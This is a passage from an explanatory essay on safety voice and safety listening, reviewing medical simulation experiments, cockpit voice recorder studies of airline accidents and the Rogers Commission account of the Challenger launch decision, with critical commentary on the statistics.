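Part of the conflict comes from sample size. An experiment with 34 trainees can reliably detect only a large effect, and the result in *Power and conflict* narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The lowest score was 2.5 in the inclusive group and 1.0 in the strict group. This is weak evidence that an inclusive manner helps, and it does not show that manner is irrelevant. Small experiments can also overstate an effect, because only large differences reach significance and some of those are partly luck. The true effect behind the students' 52-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from about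 30 to 75 points.

The manipulations also differed in strength. A trainee with a strict consultant has to guess whether an objection would be welcome, whereas the discouraging surgeon told students outright to save their questions. The surgeon experiment had no neutral group, so its results cannot separate the effect of encouragement from that of discouragement.

The measures also set different standards. A medical student who asked "Shouldn't we burn first?" and held off cutting counted as having spoken up, while an anesthesia trainee who asked a similar question in an airway emergency would score about 3 out of 6. Researchers who use the scale tend to describe such scores as a failure to challenge, but a low score can reflect good judgment. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, the main reason junior staff gave for hinting or keeping quiet was that a conscious patient could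 hear them. *Facing hierarchy*, based on interviews with eight obstetrics residents after a similar simulation, found that some just reported clinical information, while others deliberately arranged the facts to sway their supervisor. Skilled indirect persuasion of this kind may score much the same as a timid remark.

The kind of error probably matters too. The students had just learned that burning comes before cutting, so they could recognize the mistake with near certainty, and they could prevent the harm by not moving their hands. In an airway emergency, clinicians have to judge someone else's work under time pressure, and experience helps with that. In *Speak up what are the barriers to challenging seniors*, anesthetists with one to two years of training challenged a scripted airway error effectively, and those with an extra year did so faster and better.

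In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, 38 of 59 students directly challenged an anesthetist who kept failing to intubate a mannequin. A later experiment used the same design and then gave 34 of its students a second scenario, in which a doctor broke the rules for keeping equipment sterile. Of the 25 who had challenged the anesthetist, nine did not challenge this doctor. Only five of the 34 reacted to a problem with the gloves and six to one with a pad, but 15 reacted when the doctor used a line that had been in the garbage. The recordings can't show whether the others missed the subtler errors or noticed them and said nothing.

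In Pattni's experiment, the total score across all the challenges was 11 against a female anesthetist and 4 against a male one, a large difference for 29 participants. But an actor's gender comes with a particular voice, height and manner, so an experiment cannot easily separate the effect of gender from the effect of the individual actor unless many actors play each part. The experiment would be worth repeating with more actors.

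### Rudeness

A superior's manner can also do harm before anyone has a concern to raise. Cheney, in *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance*, describes a trial in BMJ Quality & Safety in which anesthesiology residents from three American centers took part in a simulated operation with hidden bleeding. The surgeon was courteous to half of them and impatient with the rest, but didn't shout at or threaten anyone. Five anesthesiologists had agreed that residents were very likely to meet such behavior in training.

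Raters who watched the recordings without knowing the study's purpose judged that 31 of 34 residents with the courteous surgeon performed at the expected level, compared with 21 of 33 with the rude one. Residents with the rude surgeon did worse at communicating, staying vigilant, and diagnosing and treating the bleeding. Most of them thought the surgeon had hurt their performance, yet they rated themselves about as highly as the other group did.

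The surgeon in this trial had not given a wrong order, so the trial did not directly test whether people would challenge one. The result does suggest that rudeness can stop people from recognizing a hazard. If staff stay quiet for that reason, a hospital that treats their silence as a lack of courage would not be addressing the cause. The raters could hear how the surgeon behaved, which may have influenced their scores, and they agreed only moderately on some items.

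### Walking the plank

In most of these experiments, participants who say nothing may be silent because they are not worried. Noort, Reader and Gillespie designed a laboratory method that deals with this problem. *Sounds of silence*, which describes the procedure, divides it into three stages. The participant is first asked, on an iPad, to think of as many uses as possible for four blocks of wood and a plank with a maximum load of 30 kg. The purpose of this task is to tell the participant how much the plank can bear, though it looks like a test of creativity.

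The participant then helps to test ideas that supposedly came from an earlier volunteer. One idea is to use the plank as a footbridge, so someone is about to walk on it even though it is rated for much less than an adult's weight. At this point, according to *Walking the Plank*, the participant has to decide whether to raise a concern or say nothing. Afterward, the participant fills out a questionnaire.

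Researchers can then combine what participants said with whether they were concerned, to calculate the share of concerned people who stayed silent. In a hypothetical group of 100 participants, suppose 50 warn about the plank, all of them concerned, and 50 say nothing, of whom 20 report that they were concerned. Then 20 of the 70 concerned participants, or 29 percent, stayed silent. Counting everyone who said nothing would give 50 percent.

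*Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) reports three studies. The first, with 129 participants, showed that the setup prompts people to speak up. The second, with 69, showed that it can also produce silence among people who are concerned, provided they have no other way to deal with the hazard. This condition matters because someone who can quietly move the plank has no need to say anything. Participants' reports of their own speaking up also differed from what the researchers observed, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys.

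Noort's doctoral thesis, *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* (2020), brings together twelve experiments with 1,222 participants. Its main experimental finding is that silence comes in degrees, although many studies record only whether a person spoke. Someone may mention part of a concern and hold back the rest, which Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) call muted safety voice in *The sounds of safety silence*. For example, a person might ask whether the plank is strong enough without mentioning the 30 kg limit. The researchers varied how prominent the hazard was, what responsibility participants had and whether anyone encouraged them to speak. These interventions changed different parts of what people said, at different stages of the hazard, so an organization that encourages people to speak may hear more about some aspects of a danger but not others.

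The method still relies on participants to report whether they were concerned, though they do so only minutes after the event. Those who said nothing as someone stepped toward the plank may prefer to say they were not worried, and being asked about the plank may make some participants worry about it for the first time.

### When nobody can be hurt

Participants in a medical simulation know that the patient is a mannequin, so the harm a warning could prevent, *H*, is close to zero. Speaking up may still have bad consequences for the speaker. The Ontario residents believed they would soon be working for the consultant they were contradicting. The decision rule therefore implies that people will speak up less in a simulator than at a bedside.

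Other features of simulation encourage people to speak. Participants know that someone is watching, and many will suspect that the exercise contains an error for them to catch. The actors may also be too mild. The staff who ran the scenario in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* thought the actors seemed dismissive and not very authoritative, and wondered whether this had made it easier to object. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, so the share of people who speak up in a simulator is a poor guide to the share who would in a hospital. Most of the Ontario residents said they would have acted the same way with a real patient, but Hofling's questionnaire shows that such predictions are unreliable.

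Differences between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy because both groups face the same artificial conditions. A surgeon who tells students to save their questions probably makes them less likely to speak up in a real operating room, as in the simulator, though the difference may not be 52 points.

The experiments also rely on trainees, so they may exaggerate how often experienced staff give in. A second-year resident has good reason to think that a consultant knows better, and the final-year residents in Ontario challenged more effectively. Some participants were not trainees, including Pattni's respiratory therapists and the practicing anesthesiologists in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, a trial of training. Experience alone is evidently not enough to stop people from giving in, since half of Delaloye's professional teams followed the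 wrong order.

Simulations also reveal very little about safety listening, because an actor plays the superior and follows a script. In the airway scenarios, the doctor has to persist with the mistake so that researchers can see how far the participant will go. A trainee who says only that the oxygen saturation is 88 percent scores 2 for an oblique remark, although a real anesthetist might have responded to it by looking at the monitor and stopping.

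## Cockpit voice recordings: what crews said before accidents

Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder, which keeps the last two hours of what the crew say, or the last 30 minutes on older models. After a crash, investigators sometimes publish a transcript. Unlike a simulation, a transcript shows how a captain responded to a warning when everyone in the cockpit was in real danger. In nearly all the accidents that researchers have studied this way, somebody mentioned a hazard.

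### Fuel running low

The crash of United Airlines Flight 173 was a major reason investigators became interested in how crews talk to each other. On 28 December 1978 the aircraft was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew noticed a problem with the landing gear, and the captain circled for about an hour while they dealt with it. At about 5:50 p.m. he told the flight engineer to work out their landing weight after another fifteen minutes in the air. The engineer answered, "Not enough", and added that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". Somebody said, "Right." About 25 minutes later the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

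The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the captain for not responding properly to what his crew told him about fuel. It also found that the other two flight crew members had either not grasped how serious the situation was or had failed to get their concern across. But the engineer was hardly timid, since he named the problem and said when it would become serious. The aircraft kept circling even after somebody agreed with him. The accident helped persuade airlines to adopt crew resource management (CRM).

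In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) used this transcript and seven others to test whether the wording of a remark affects how others respond to it. They divided the conversations into 1,725 speech acts, such as requests, reports and acknowledgments, and rated how mitigated, or softened, each one was. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is slightly mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated. A fourth level, aggravated, covers remarks ruder than a plain order. Six airline crew members rated a sample of 31 remarks and agreed with the researchers 80 percent of the time.

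Subordinates worded requests to their superiors more indirectly than superiors worded requests to them. Everyone became more direct once the whole crew had recognized an emergency. Crew members were more likely to let a new topic drop if a colleague had raised it indirectly. Of the 62 suggestions that needed the captain's approval, those he never approved were, on average, worded more indirectly than those he approved.

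This does not prove that bolder wording would have worked. People also hedge when they are unsure, and a captain may have good reason to disregard a doubtful suggestion. The statistical tests treated each remark as a separate observation, but the remarks came from 25 speakers on eight flights, so the evidence is weaker than the number of remarks suggests.

### From hint to command

In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), Fischer and Orasanu gave 157 male pilots from three American airlines eight short descriptions of a colleague's error and asked for the exact words they would use to correct it. In one, the other pilot is flying toward a thunderstorm. The researchers sorted requests for the other pilot to act into six types, listed here from command to hint. A "return" is an echo on the weather radar.

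| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted. When the risk was high, commands rose from 47 to 63 percent of captains' requests. First officers were four times as likely to state what the crew was obliged to do, but they did so only 16 percent of the time and still hinted more often than anything else. They became more indirect when the situation was dangerous and the captain's mistake was also highly embarrassing. Thirty-one female pilots showed the same difference between ranks.

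Air Florida Flight 90, one of the eight accidents in the 1986 study, shows how a real first officer worded his concerns. The aircraft took off from Washington in heavy snow on 13 January 1982 and hit a bridge over the Potomac River. Seventy-eight people died, including four on the bridge. There was ice on the wings, and ice in the engine sensors made the gauges show more thrust than the engines were producing. The official transcript includes these remarks by the first officer, ranked from least to most direct:

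- While they waited to take off, he drew attention to another aircraft: "See all those icicles on the back there".
- During the takeoff roll, apparently looking at the engine instruments, he asked, "That don't seem right, does it?"
- He then said, "that's not right."
- Before takeoff, he had suggested checking the tops of the wings again. The captain replied that they would get to go in a minute.

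The first officer never gave an order to abandon the takeoff. When he said the reading was wrong, the captain answered, "Yes it is, there's eighty", meaning their speed in knots. The first officer objected once more, then added, "maybe it is."

"That's not right" is blunt enough to count as direct on the 1986 scale. By Fischer and Orasanu's definition it is still a hint, because it points to a problem without naming an action. The captain must still work out what is wrong and what to do, in this case within seconds. Telling first officers to be more assertive may therefore solve only part of the problem, because a person can be assertive about a reading without having decided what it means.

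Fischer and Orasanu also asked 63 pilots how effective each wording would be if someone used it on them. Captains and first officers both rated crew obligation statements above commands, even when the risk was high. They judged a request more effective, and no less direct, when it included a reason. On this evidence, the first officer might have done best to say something like "These readings don't agree, we need to stop."

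Captains also rated first officers' hints as more effective than their commands, which seems inconsistent with the accident transcripts. This may be because the researchers defined an effective remark as one that suits the problem and keeps a positive atmosphere in the crew, so a rude remark that saved the aircraft could score badly. The captains also read the hints on paper, with nothing else to attend to.

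### Warnings in 172 accidents

Goguen and colleagues chose transcripts that showed a breakdown in crew coordination, so their sample cannot show how often crews raise a hazard before an accident. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, therefore collected all the transcripts they could find in three online databases. Of the 372 they found, they kept 172 after removing duplicates, files they could not retrieve and transcripts not in English. The accidents happened between 1962 and 2018 and involved airlines from 42 countries. They killed 11,001 people, by a rough estimate 15 percent of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over those years.

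The analysis covers 14,128 conversational turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks. Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a potential danger or expressed concern. Routine checklist talk did not count. They then looked at the next three turns and scored the response:

- 2 if someone acted immediately
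- 1 if someone agreed or responded favorably
- 0 if nobody responded
- −1 if someone disagreed or responded negatively

Somebody spoke up about a hazard in all but two of the accidents. One exception was Air India 182, where a bomb destroyed the plane. On average, 14 percent of speaking turns included a safety concern.

Crews generally listened better than the Bromiley case might suggest. The average listening score was 0.89, close to agreement, and in 82 accidents every response was favorable. But in 33 accidents, about one in five, crew members repeatedly listened poorly. In 1974 the first officer of TWA 514 said, "I hate the altitude jumping around," while the captain was trying to see the ground. The captain did not respond, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

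Listening well did not always prevent an accident. On SAS 751, the crew recognized that the engines were failing, but the engines had already taken in ice from the wings and the crew could not fix them. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot said "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but it was too late to avoid a collision that killed 24 people.

Where listening was poorer, safety voice made up a smaller share of the conversation. Noort and colleagues conclude that poor responses discourage people from speaking again. This is plausible, and Swiss oncology staff also became less willing to speak after a warning had failed. But the association is weak, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation between transcripts. It also comes from comparing whole transcripts, so it cannot show that people went quiet after a bad response. The association could also arise because crews with little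 time left say less and respond less.

### National culture and rank

Noort and colleagues also tested whether power distance affects what crews say. They scored each crew by the country where its airline was registered, using the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's national index of power distance.

Junior crew raised fewer hazards where power distance was higher. The odds ratio was 0.992 per point. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so each extra point on the index multiplies the odds that a junior's turn contains safety voice by 0.992. One point makes almost no difference, but the effect compounds. Over 50 points, about half the scale, it comes to

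0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.67

which means that the odds are about 1.5 times lower. Suppose juniors on one airline raise a hazard in 14 of every 100 turns. Their odds are 14 to 86, or 0.163. On an airline 50 points higher the odds would be 0.109, or about 10 turns in 100. This is a noticeable drop, but those juniors are still far from silent. Captains went the other way, with an odds ratio of 1.006 per point, so in high-power-distance airlines more of the warnings came from the top.

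In the transcripts, captains at airlines in hierarchical (high-power-distance) cultures did not respond noticeably worse to juniors than other captains did. The transcripts therefore do not support the usual explanation that juniors in these cultures learn not to speak up because captains listen badly. Juniors may instead hold back because they expect a bad response, or because contradicting a captain seems improper however he would respond. Detert and Edmondson found similar unspoken rules in offices.

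The airline's country is a crude measure of its pilots' attitudes, since many pilots work abroad. Fischer and Orasanu give another reason for caution. When they presented the same written incidents to 376 pilots from three European countries, the gap in directness between captains and first officers was narrower than among American pilots. Attitude surveys had found more hierarchy in European cockpits than in American ones, which suggested a wider gap.

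### Before and after 1981

Because airlines began to introduce CRM training around 1980, Noort and colleagues compared accidents before and after 1981. They expected both safety voice and listening to have improved. Listening had improved, but safety voice made up a smaller share of the conversation in later accidents. Both changes occurred mainly in airlines from low-power-distance countries.

They offer two explanations for a drop in safety voice before accidents. One is that captains may respond to the first warning, so nobody needs to repeat it. The other is that training may prevent the accidents that a warning would have been enough to stop, so the data are left with accidents in which crews said less or could do less. In either case, the drop could be a sign that training works.

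Less encouraging explanations are also possible. Most later aircraft have no flight engineer, so one fewer person can warn the captain. Recorders have also changed. Suppose a 30-minute recording captures a crew's last 100 speaking turns, and the crew raises hazards in 15 of them, so safety voice makes up 15 percent. If a newer recorder also preserves 200 turns of routine talk from earlier in the flight, and the transcript includes them, the figure falls to 5 percent even though the crew behaved the same way.

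The evidence that listening improved is also hard to check. The paper reports an *F* statistic of 1.685, with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom, and a *p* value below 0.001, but an *F* that small would give a *p* value of about 0.2. The degrees of freedom may be a misprint. The finding that crews listened to juniors less than to captains has the same problem. Both results are best treated as provisional until someone reanalyzes the public data.

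### Testing the headline

Somebody spoke up on all but two flights, but this does not rule out silence as a problem in cockpits. Noort and colleagues come close to ruling it out when they write that earlier research wrongly assumed the central problem to be a simple absence of safety voice. But they counted a flight as having safety voice if anyone on the flight crew, including the captain, raised a hazard once. Their earlier review had estimated that people raise about 44 percent of their concerns. If every crew had eight separate concerns and a 44 percent chance of raising each one, the chance of raising none would be 0.56⁸, or about 1 percent. Somebody would then speak up on 99 percent of flights, almost exactly what the transcripts show, even though crews would keep most of their concerns to themselves.

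The paper also counts late remarks. One of its examples of the best kind of listening comes from United 173. The captain said they could not reach a nearby airport, the first officer replied, "We can't make anything", and the captain told him to declare an emergency. The paper scores the captain's response as immediate action, although the engines were already failing for lack of fuel.

Hindsight probably affected the coding too. *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), which documents the dataset, explains that the researchers kept a summary of each accident alongside its transcript to help with interpretation. Someone who knows that an aircraft hit a mountain is more likely to read a question about the altitude as a warning. Coders also compared their judgments of safety voice on only two transcripts, with 291 turns, which is few for a dataset of 172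 transcripts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was an acceptable 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers give no such figure for listening.

The hardest problem to fix is that every flight in the data ended in an accident. In an invented example, somebody warns of a serious hazard on 17,000 flights, and 170 of them crash. On some other flights with a serious hazard, nobody says anything, and two of those crash. The accident files would then show a warning in 170 of the 172 crashes. To judge whether the warnings helped, we would also need to know how many of the flights without a warning landed safely.

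| | Flights with a warning | Of which crashed | Flights without a warning | Of which crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking up works | 17,000 | 170 (1%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Speaking up does nothing | 17,000 | 170 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |

The accident files are identical in both rows, even though a warning cuts the risk of a crash by nine-tenths in the first and makes no difference in the second. The same problem applies to listening, because a captain who heeds a warning in time usually lands the aircraft, leaving no transcript to study. Noort and colleagues acknowledge this and call for data from normal flights and near misses, which airlines tightly restrict.

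The recordings show that crews don't usually crash without anyone having mentioned a danger. But they can't show whether silence or poor listening causes more accidents, because the airline crews who told Bienefeld and Grote that they often stayed silent could be describing cockpits like the ones recorded.

### Adding near misses

In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) analyzed 45 incidents, including flights that ended safely: 15 with deaths, 15 with damage but no deaths, and 15 with neither. They also counted warnings from air traffic controllers, other aircraft and, in one case, a passenger whose pilot had become incapacitated.

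Their main change was to stop treating disagreement as poor listening. A good listener should refuse when the speaker is wrong or asks for something impossible. They argue that listening should be judged by whether the listener engages with the concern. They describe six behaviors, and the last two are failures to engage.

| Behavior | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Acts on the concern | A controller saw Virgin Australia 669 taking off from the wrong runway and told it to stop, and the crew stopped |
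| Declining | Refuses because the speaker is mistaken or the request is impossible | The captain of US Airways 1549, with both engines out, turned down a runway he could not reach |
| Questioning | Checks whether someone spoke, or what they meant | Delta 191's first officer mentioned lightning and the captain asked, "What?" |
| Elaborating | Adds information and helps work out the problem | The crew of UPS 1307 discussed a smell of burning wood and traced it to the cargo |
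| Dismissing | Ignores the concern or brushes it aside | Kalitta 808's flight engineer said they were not getting their airspeed back, and the captain asked where the runway's strobe light was |
| Token listening | Agrees aloud but does not act accordingly | The pilot of a small Cessna said he was climbing when he was descending |

The last category addresses a gap in the 2021 scoring, which awards a point for a favorable reply even if no action follows. The "Right" on United 173 looks like token listening, though nobody knows who said it.

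When a warning fails, the speaker can escalate it by repeating it more urgently, or someone else can amplify it. In 1999 United 1448 landed at night in thick fog, took a wrong turn and ended up at the edge of the runway it had just left. The crew told the controller where they thought they were, but she did not believe they were near a runway. She let a FedEx aircraft take off, and it passed close above them. When they tried again, she told them, "please don't talk". She then cleared US Airways 2998 for takeoff, but its crew said they would stay off all runways until someone worked out what was going on. She questioned United 1448 properly and established its position only after that.

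The crew of United 1448 had repeated their warning several times without success. The US Airways crew succeeded partly because they could refuse to take off even if the controller disagreed with them or ignored what they said. Giving people the authority to stop an operation can therefore protect against poor listening in a way that better wording cannot.

Pandolfo and colleagues propose that engaging with a concern prevents harm by giving everyone the same, accurate picture of the situation. Air New Zealand 901 shows why accuracy matters. In 1979 the first officer asked where Mount Erebus was, and a guide on board told him it was to the left. The crew discussed the question and agreed on the answer, but the mountain was straight ahead, and they flew into it. Under the 2021 scoring, a friendly reply like the guide's would probably count as good listening.

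The comparison between crashes and near misses has three weaknesses. All the incidents without damage come from air traffic control radio, which does not carry what pilots say to each other, so they would not include a captain ignoring a first officer on a flight that landed safely. The researchers also excluded incidents in which nobody spoke up, and they knew how each incident ended when they judged how people had listened. The 45 cases are better suited to describing kinds of listening than to showing which kinds prevent crashes.

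In her doctoral thesis, *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), the lead researcher extended the work to 412 incidents. She found that good listening helped crews recover an accurate picture of the situation, and that incidents were less severe when they did. This is the most direct evidence so far that listening affects outcomes, but the amount of time a crew has affects both how well it can listen and how severe the incident is.

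For the larger analysis she used EARS, a coding tool that *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025) describes. It uses the same six behaviors, plus escalating and amplifying. Three coders applied it to 110 transcripts they had not seen before. Their agreement was 0.87, compared with 0.62 on the same measure in the 2021 study, though the earlier figure was for spotting safety voice and this one is for classifying responses to it. A fourth coder, new to the project, reached the same level on 50 of the transcripts. The coders differed most in how often they used declining, dismissing and token listening, which were all rare. Two of these are the failures that a safety researcher would most want to count, and to tell declining from dismissing, a coder has to judge whether a captain who said no had first considered the concern.

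When someone in these transcripts raised a concern, the listener most often acted on it, elaborated on it or questioned it. An earlier analysis of the English hospital scandal at Mid Staffordshire, where poor care led to many deaths, found that staff most often acknowledged a complaint and then did nothing. Training may explain part of the difference, since pilots and controllers practice communication and hospital staff often do not. Personal danger may also matter, because pilots who ignore a warning can die in the crash, while a hospital manager or an executive deciding whether to launch a spacecraft does not face the same risk.

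## The Challenger inquiry: engineers who objected and were overruled

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. Thiokol's managers backed them at first, then talked it over among themselves for half an hour and reversed the recommendation.

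The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, questioned people from both organizations and printed long extracts from their testimony. The witnesses spoke from memory, with their reputations at stake, but they agreed on most of the sequence of events.

### The joint and the cold

Each booster was a stack of steel segments that workers joined at the launch site. At each joint, known as a "field joint", the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Putty on the inside was supposed to keep the burning gas away from the rings.

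At ignition, the pressure inside the booster pushed the primary O-ring into the gap in the joint to seal it. The same pressure also bent the joint, so the gap widened for about six-tenths of a second. If the ring didn't seal the gap before it opened too far, hot gas blew past the ring ("blow-by") and ate into the rubber ("erosion"). A secondary O-ring was a backup, but the widening gap could leave that one loose too.

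Cold slowed the O-ring's return to its shape after it was squeezed. According to the Commission, a ring at 75°F was five times as responsive as one at 30°F. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was at 28°F, give or take five degrees. Elsewhere the report gives the joint's temperature as 31°F, the figure later analyses generally use. Smoke puffed from the joint less than a second after ignition, and a flame appeared there at about 58 seconds.

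### Eight years of warnings

The first warnings came from NASA engineers. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Thiokol's engineers did not expect the opening to cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

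The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. After more damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so both organizations treated the difference, about 5 percent, as a safety margin and kept flying. In April 1985 a ring in another kind of joint, at the nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He then waived the constraint for the next six flights.

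Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, had begun to worry about cold after a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature up to then. Gas had got past the primary ring in two field joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made such leaks more likely, but that the condition was acceptable. For its presentation to the most senior review board, Marshall cut an 18-page analysis to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

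On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if what had happened in the nozzle joint happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean loss of human life. He asked for a dedicated team to fix the field joint first. In the memo he named the hazard, the likely result and the action he wanted, without mitigated speech.

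Lund announced a task force three weeks later, but its members struggled to get help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager involved with the task force, began an October report with the word "HELP!" Pandolfo and colleagues might call the company's response token listening, because the company agreed with the warning but then did too little about it.

Ebeling had also come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, and he told other members of the team. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced the concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Telling his teammates would not count as speaking up under Kane and colleagues' definition, which requires telling someone with the power to act, but it would under a looser one.

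In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and argued against the launch a few weeks later, sent the letter to NASA. By 23 January, days before the accident, the system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

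### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, Ebeling called McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch, and told him the forecast low was 18°F. McDonald asked for a teleconference and told Ebeling to involve Lund, because he wanted the engineers, not the program managers, to make the decision.

In a short first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought NASA should delay the launch until around noon or the afternoon. Two Marshall managers understood this differently. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

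The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring would take longer to seal. When asked to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't, but that the conditions were moving "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that there had also been blow-by on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F had been much worse. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

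Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching either. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. At some point that night, Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. He testified that he did not think this remark had gone out over the phone line.

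Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's staff in Utah talked for about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both men stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision without polling the engineers.

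At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Boisjoly, who was in the room, testified that managers had the right to decide and that he saw no point in doing more. Thiokol had muted its line, so the people at NASA did not hear the argument in Utah. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, told the Commission he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. That claim was easy to make after the accident, but Hardy had said during the call that he would not overrule the contractor, so an engineer who spoke up then might have stopped the launch.

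Researchers disagree about whether Challenger was a case of silence or of ignored warnings, partly because the engineers objected plainly to their own managers but, once overruled, said nothing to their customer, NASA, which might have listened.

### What the launch officials never heard

McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida throughout Thiokol's half-hour discussion. He understood that NASA had qualified the booster only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours even if the outside air were 100 below zero.

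McDonald later said that he refused to sign the recommendation to launch. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. Kilminster signed this one and faxed it to Florida. McDonald then argued that they should also wait because of ice on the launch pad and rough seas that were driving back the ships sent to recover the boosters. According to the Commission's chronology, someone told him that the decision was not his concern and that his points would be passed on as advice.

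Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. and discussed the ships and the ice, but not the O-rings. At 5 a.m. Mulloy told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it, but Lucas was outside the chain of launch decisions. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas, and NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore, all testified that they had not known Thiokol objected. Mulloy said that his level of management had settled the issue and that no launch rule required him to report it to higher levels. Commissioner General Donald Kutyna compared this to arguing with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off and not mentioning it to the pilot.

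Communication also failed that morning over the ice, though the ice did not cause the accident. Rocco Petrone, who headed the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them, a corporate vice president, softened the warning much as a first officer does with a captain, telling the launch meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's shuttle engineering director did not take this as a recommendation against launching, and the Commission agreed that it was ambiguous.

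### The flights without damage

There were 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. Engineers could inspect the booster joints from 23 of them, because one pair of boosters sank. Seven of the 23 flights had damage in the field joints, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those seven flights alone show little pattern, since the coldest and the warmest each had two damaged rings. The Commission found that the managers had compared only the flights with damage and left out the rest.

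The picture changes when the other 16 flights are included. Simonoff (1999), in a statistics handout, gives the figures for all 23:

| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

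7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004

or about one in 250. This overstates the case slightly, because the dividing line at 65°F comes from looking at the data.

The damage had another possible cause. In 1984 NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the field joints for leaks to 200 pounds per square inch, which blew holes in the putty and let gas through to the rings. All four cold flights came after that change, but so did 11 warmer flights. Only two of the warmer flights had damage, so the higher pressure can't account for the whole pattern.

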